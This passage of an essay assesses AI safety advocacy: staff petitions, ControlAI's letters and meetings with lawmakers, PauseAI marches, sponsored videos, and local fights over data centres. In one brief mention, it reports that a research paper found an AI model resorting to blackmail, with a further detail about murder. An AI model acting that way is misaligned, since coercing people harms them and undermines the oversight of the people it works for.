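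AI company employees have more to lose by signing a statement. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. There were 1,134 of them on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Only 37 names were added after the first count, presumably because the organisers had gathered most signatures before publishing.

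Signing may have felt fairly safe, since the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The request was also mild, as it asked for the means to slow down later and people could sign it while continuing to build new models. Even so, a thousand AI company employees probably have more influence over AI than a thousand members of the public, so comparing the sizes of this list and the 2025 one isn't very informative.

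### Writing to politicians, and meeting them

ControlAI gives people online tools and a prepared message that make it easy to write to a politician. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that more than 30,000 people in the US and Britain had used the tools to send over 160,000 messages. ControlAI has since raised the message count to over 195,000. The number of people is the better measure, because each sent more than five messages on average.

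Messages that are easy to send may also have less influence. Legislators' staff have repeatedly told researchers that they value letters constituents write themselves, and mass-produced emails might even do harm. A campaign that asked for original letters would produce fewer messages but could still have more influence.

The best evidence on how much the messages achieve comes from Britain. ControlAI asks members of the UK's parliaments to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 (lgonza, 2026, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails, which gained an estimated five to ten of those signatories, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

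Meetings worked much better. About three staff held more than 160 of them, and roughly half of the politicians they met who hadn't already backed the campaign went on to sign. Three people working for sixteen months comes to about eight working days for each of the 125 signatures.

These numbers somewhat overstate the effect of the meetings. ControlAI contacted every parliamentarian it could, and lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9% of the total. That implies a total of around 1,400, so the meetings reached at most about one parliamentarian in nine. Politicians who agree to discuss superintelligence with a nonprofit they have never heard of are probably more open to the idea than the rest. The estimate for the emails is rough too, because some of the five to ten might have signed after a briefing anyway.

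The analysis also has a declared conflict of interest, as its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They chose eight other British campaigns to compare with ControlAI and judged ControlAI among the fastest and cheapest. Several of the eight, including the Big Ask and Zero Hour, relied on public pressure.

| Campaign | What the public did | Lawmakers who signed | Time |
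|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law (2005) | About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs | 412 | 3.5 years |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 75,523 people registered as supporters | 246 | 5.5 years |
| ControlAI (2024) | Subscribers sent over 10,000 emails | 125 | 16 months |

ControlAI collected signatures faster than Zero Hour, on a subject that hardly any politician had considered before. But the Big Ask got Parliament to pass the Climate Change Act. The 412 MPs who backed it had only added their names to a parliamentary motion, which is easier than signing ControlAI's statement, and most people already accepted that the climate was changing. Many organisations had joined the campaign, so the letters were not the only reason the law passed.

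ControlAI's supporters have also started to ask for laws. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By September, politicians in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

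Politicians can also agree with a cause and do little for it. PauseAI thinks this is because they lack voters who care. It says the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position at a conference it held in Brussels in February 2026, but asked for more public support. Miotti puts more emphasis on ignorance, arguing that most decision-makers have never heard the case.

The British figures support Miotti on getting politicians to sign a statement, because half of them signed after a conversation, with little pressure from voters. The figures don't show that this changes government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, in roughly the period when ControlAI was winning over backbenchers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has now briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, but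 more briefings may win more signatures without changing who ministers listen to.

### Turning up

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat group. By 2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 altogether. Its first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. In February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, Assemble and other groups. PauseAI counted 300 people and called the march the largest AI safety protest so far.

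PauseAI advertised the London march, the first coalition march of AI activist groups, on a sign-up page that at one stage listed 92 people as going. Unless many people registered late, most of the 300 marchers heard about the march some other way, perhaps from the other groups. Protests elsewhere have been much smaller. PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* lists seven people as having gone to a march from the Capitol to the State Department, though others may have come without signing up.

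Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told a podcast that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2009 about a culture in which people show their intelligence by disagreeing. But a small protest can also put off people who are willing to protest. Transformer reports that Michael Trazzi went to a short PauseAI demonstration, decided that it wouldn't put pressure on any company, and later went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He was willing to do something much harder once he believed it could work.

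The London total also includes people who came for different reasons. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone describes mixed feelings about marching with people whose other complaints about AI, such as its water use, the writer considered "dumb". PauseAI says that people who had come because of present harms came to support a pause at an assembly after the march. Another attendee disputes this, saying that each table only listed its worries, that nobody changed their mind, and that the organisers had chosen the pause as their demand before the march began.

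Some critics think a bigger movement could make things worse. Anton Leicht, a researcher quoted by Transformer, expects a broad coalition to end up promoting misguided proposals. Others fear that AI companies or skilled politicians would take over the movement for their own ends. If these critics are right, the number of marchers is a poor measure of success, even for people who want a pause.

PauseAI also asks people for more of their time than an afternoon. A software developer who had been listening to podcasts about AI since 2025 watched a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference in January 2026, and says it "convinced me to finally get off my ass". The developer joined the chat group, got a friendly welcome, and in February went to Brussels, where they met other worried people in person for the first time. By March they had quit their job to volunteer full-time. This is one person's story,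 but it resembles those of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows, who had also known the arguments for some time before they met anyone acting on them.

Writing to a politician can be hard for a beginner. One volunteer in Australia spent about six hours on their first email. When they got a meeting, one of the politician's staff said no constituent had raised AI before. Polls showed that most Australians were worried about AI, so the volunteer concluded that worried people do not necessarily contact their politicians. PauseAI Australia now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting or attend in their place. Its volunteers have good reason to expect this to help, but they were still working out how to track what each action achieved.

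### Millions of views

Campaigners have also started paying people who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Hank Green, who made the sponsorship deal for SciShow, told the newspaper he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

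The two videos had about 3.4 million views between them. By January 2026, roughly 30,000 people had contacted a lawmaker through ControlAI. If all of them had come from those two videos, that would be one person for every 113 views. The real rate must be lower, since ControlAI worked with creators on 14 videos and also found supporters in other ways. But even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 3,400 people writing to their representatives, which is more than have pledged to march in Washington.

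Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released a video whose title said that an AI model had resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder", using a detail from the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The whole channel has a little over 300,000 subscribers, so at most about 3% of those views led to a subscription, which takes one click. The new title got more people to watch, but the additional viewers may have been less interested.

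Funders are spending steadily on this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts dealt with AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as extinction.

Cost per view is easy to calculate but not very useful. Suppose a campaign pays $50,000 for a video that gets 1.6 million views, or about 3 cents per view. If one view in 1,000 leads somebody to write to a politician, the campaign pays $31 for each person who writes. If only one in 20,000 does, it pays $625. A campaign could find out which figure is closer by giving each video its own link and counting the people who use it to send a message, though this would miss anyone who wrote later without using the link.

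### The data centre next door

Local campaigns against a new data centre have drawn more people than marches about extinction. These campaigners complain about water, electricity bills and noise, which will affect them soon and where they live. That may explain the larger numbers, but so could any of several other differences between the campaigns and the marches. The turnout alone therefore doesn't show that AI safety campaigners should talk about nearer harms, though some of the message tests suggested they should.

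One is that a planning meeting takes an evening and a short drive, while a march in Washington might take a weekend and a plane ticket. Neighbours also know each other and can ask each other to come, whereas people who worry about extinction are scattered, and some, like the developer who went to Brussels, have never met anyone else who does. Most importantly, a local council votes on a particular building on a particular date and can refuse permission, but no single official can do that for superintelligence everywhere.

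Residents near Three Mile Island had all these advantages after the nuclear accident there, yet only 13% of those who agreed with the local group's goals took part. Successful campaigns are also easier to notice, because a data centre that opens without complaint usually doesn't get into the news.

An experiment could test whether the subject of a campaign affects how many people turn out. Before a planning meeting, campaigners could send a leaflet about water and bills to a random half of a town's households, and a leaflet about extinction to the other half. Both groups would have the same journey, neighbours and decision to influence. If the leaflet about water and bills still brought out many more people, that would show that nearer harms are better at getting people to act.

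### Who would have acted anyway?

Somebody already furious about AI might write to their MP even without ControlAI's prepared message, but ControlAI would count them among its 30,000 just as it would somebody who had never written to a politician. The same person might also sign the 2025 statement and march in London, so adding the totals would count them three times. Each alarming new AI model also probably brought campaigns some supporters they had done nothing to recruit.

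ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute don't seem to have published any trial in which they sent an appeal to a random part of their audience and withheld it from the rest. Social Change Lab counted real signatures in its trial, but it recruited people for research and gave them something to read, which is not how most people come across a campaign.

ControlAI has enough supporters for a good trial, unlike the Singularity Institute in 2012. About 50,000 people on its mailing list are British. It could ask a random half of them to write to their MP and send the other half only the usual news. If 2% of those sent only the news wrote to their MP, the trial would reliably detect an increase to about 2.4% among those asked.

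Finding out whether the emails change MPs' minds would be much harder. ControlAI could ask supporters in a random half of the 650 constituencies to email their MPs, then compare how many MPs in each half sign its statement. But fewer than 50 MPs had signed by May 2026, so even a gap of ten signatures could easily arise by chance. A more common outcome, such as an MP agreeing to a meeting, would be a better measure.
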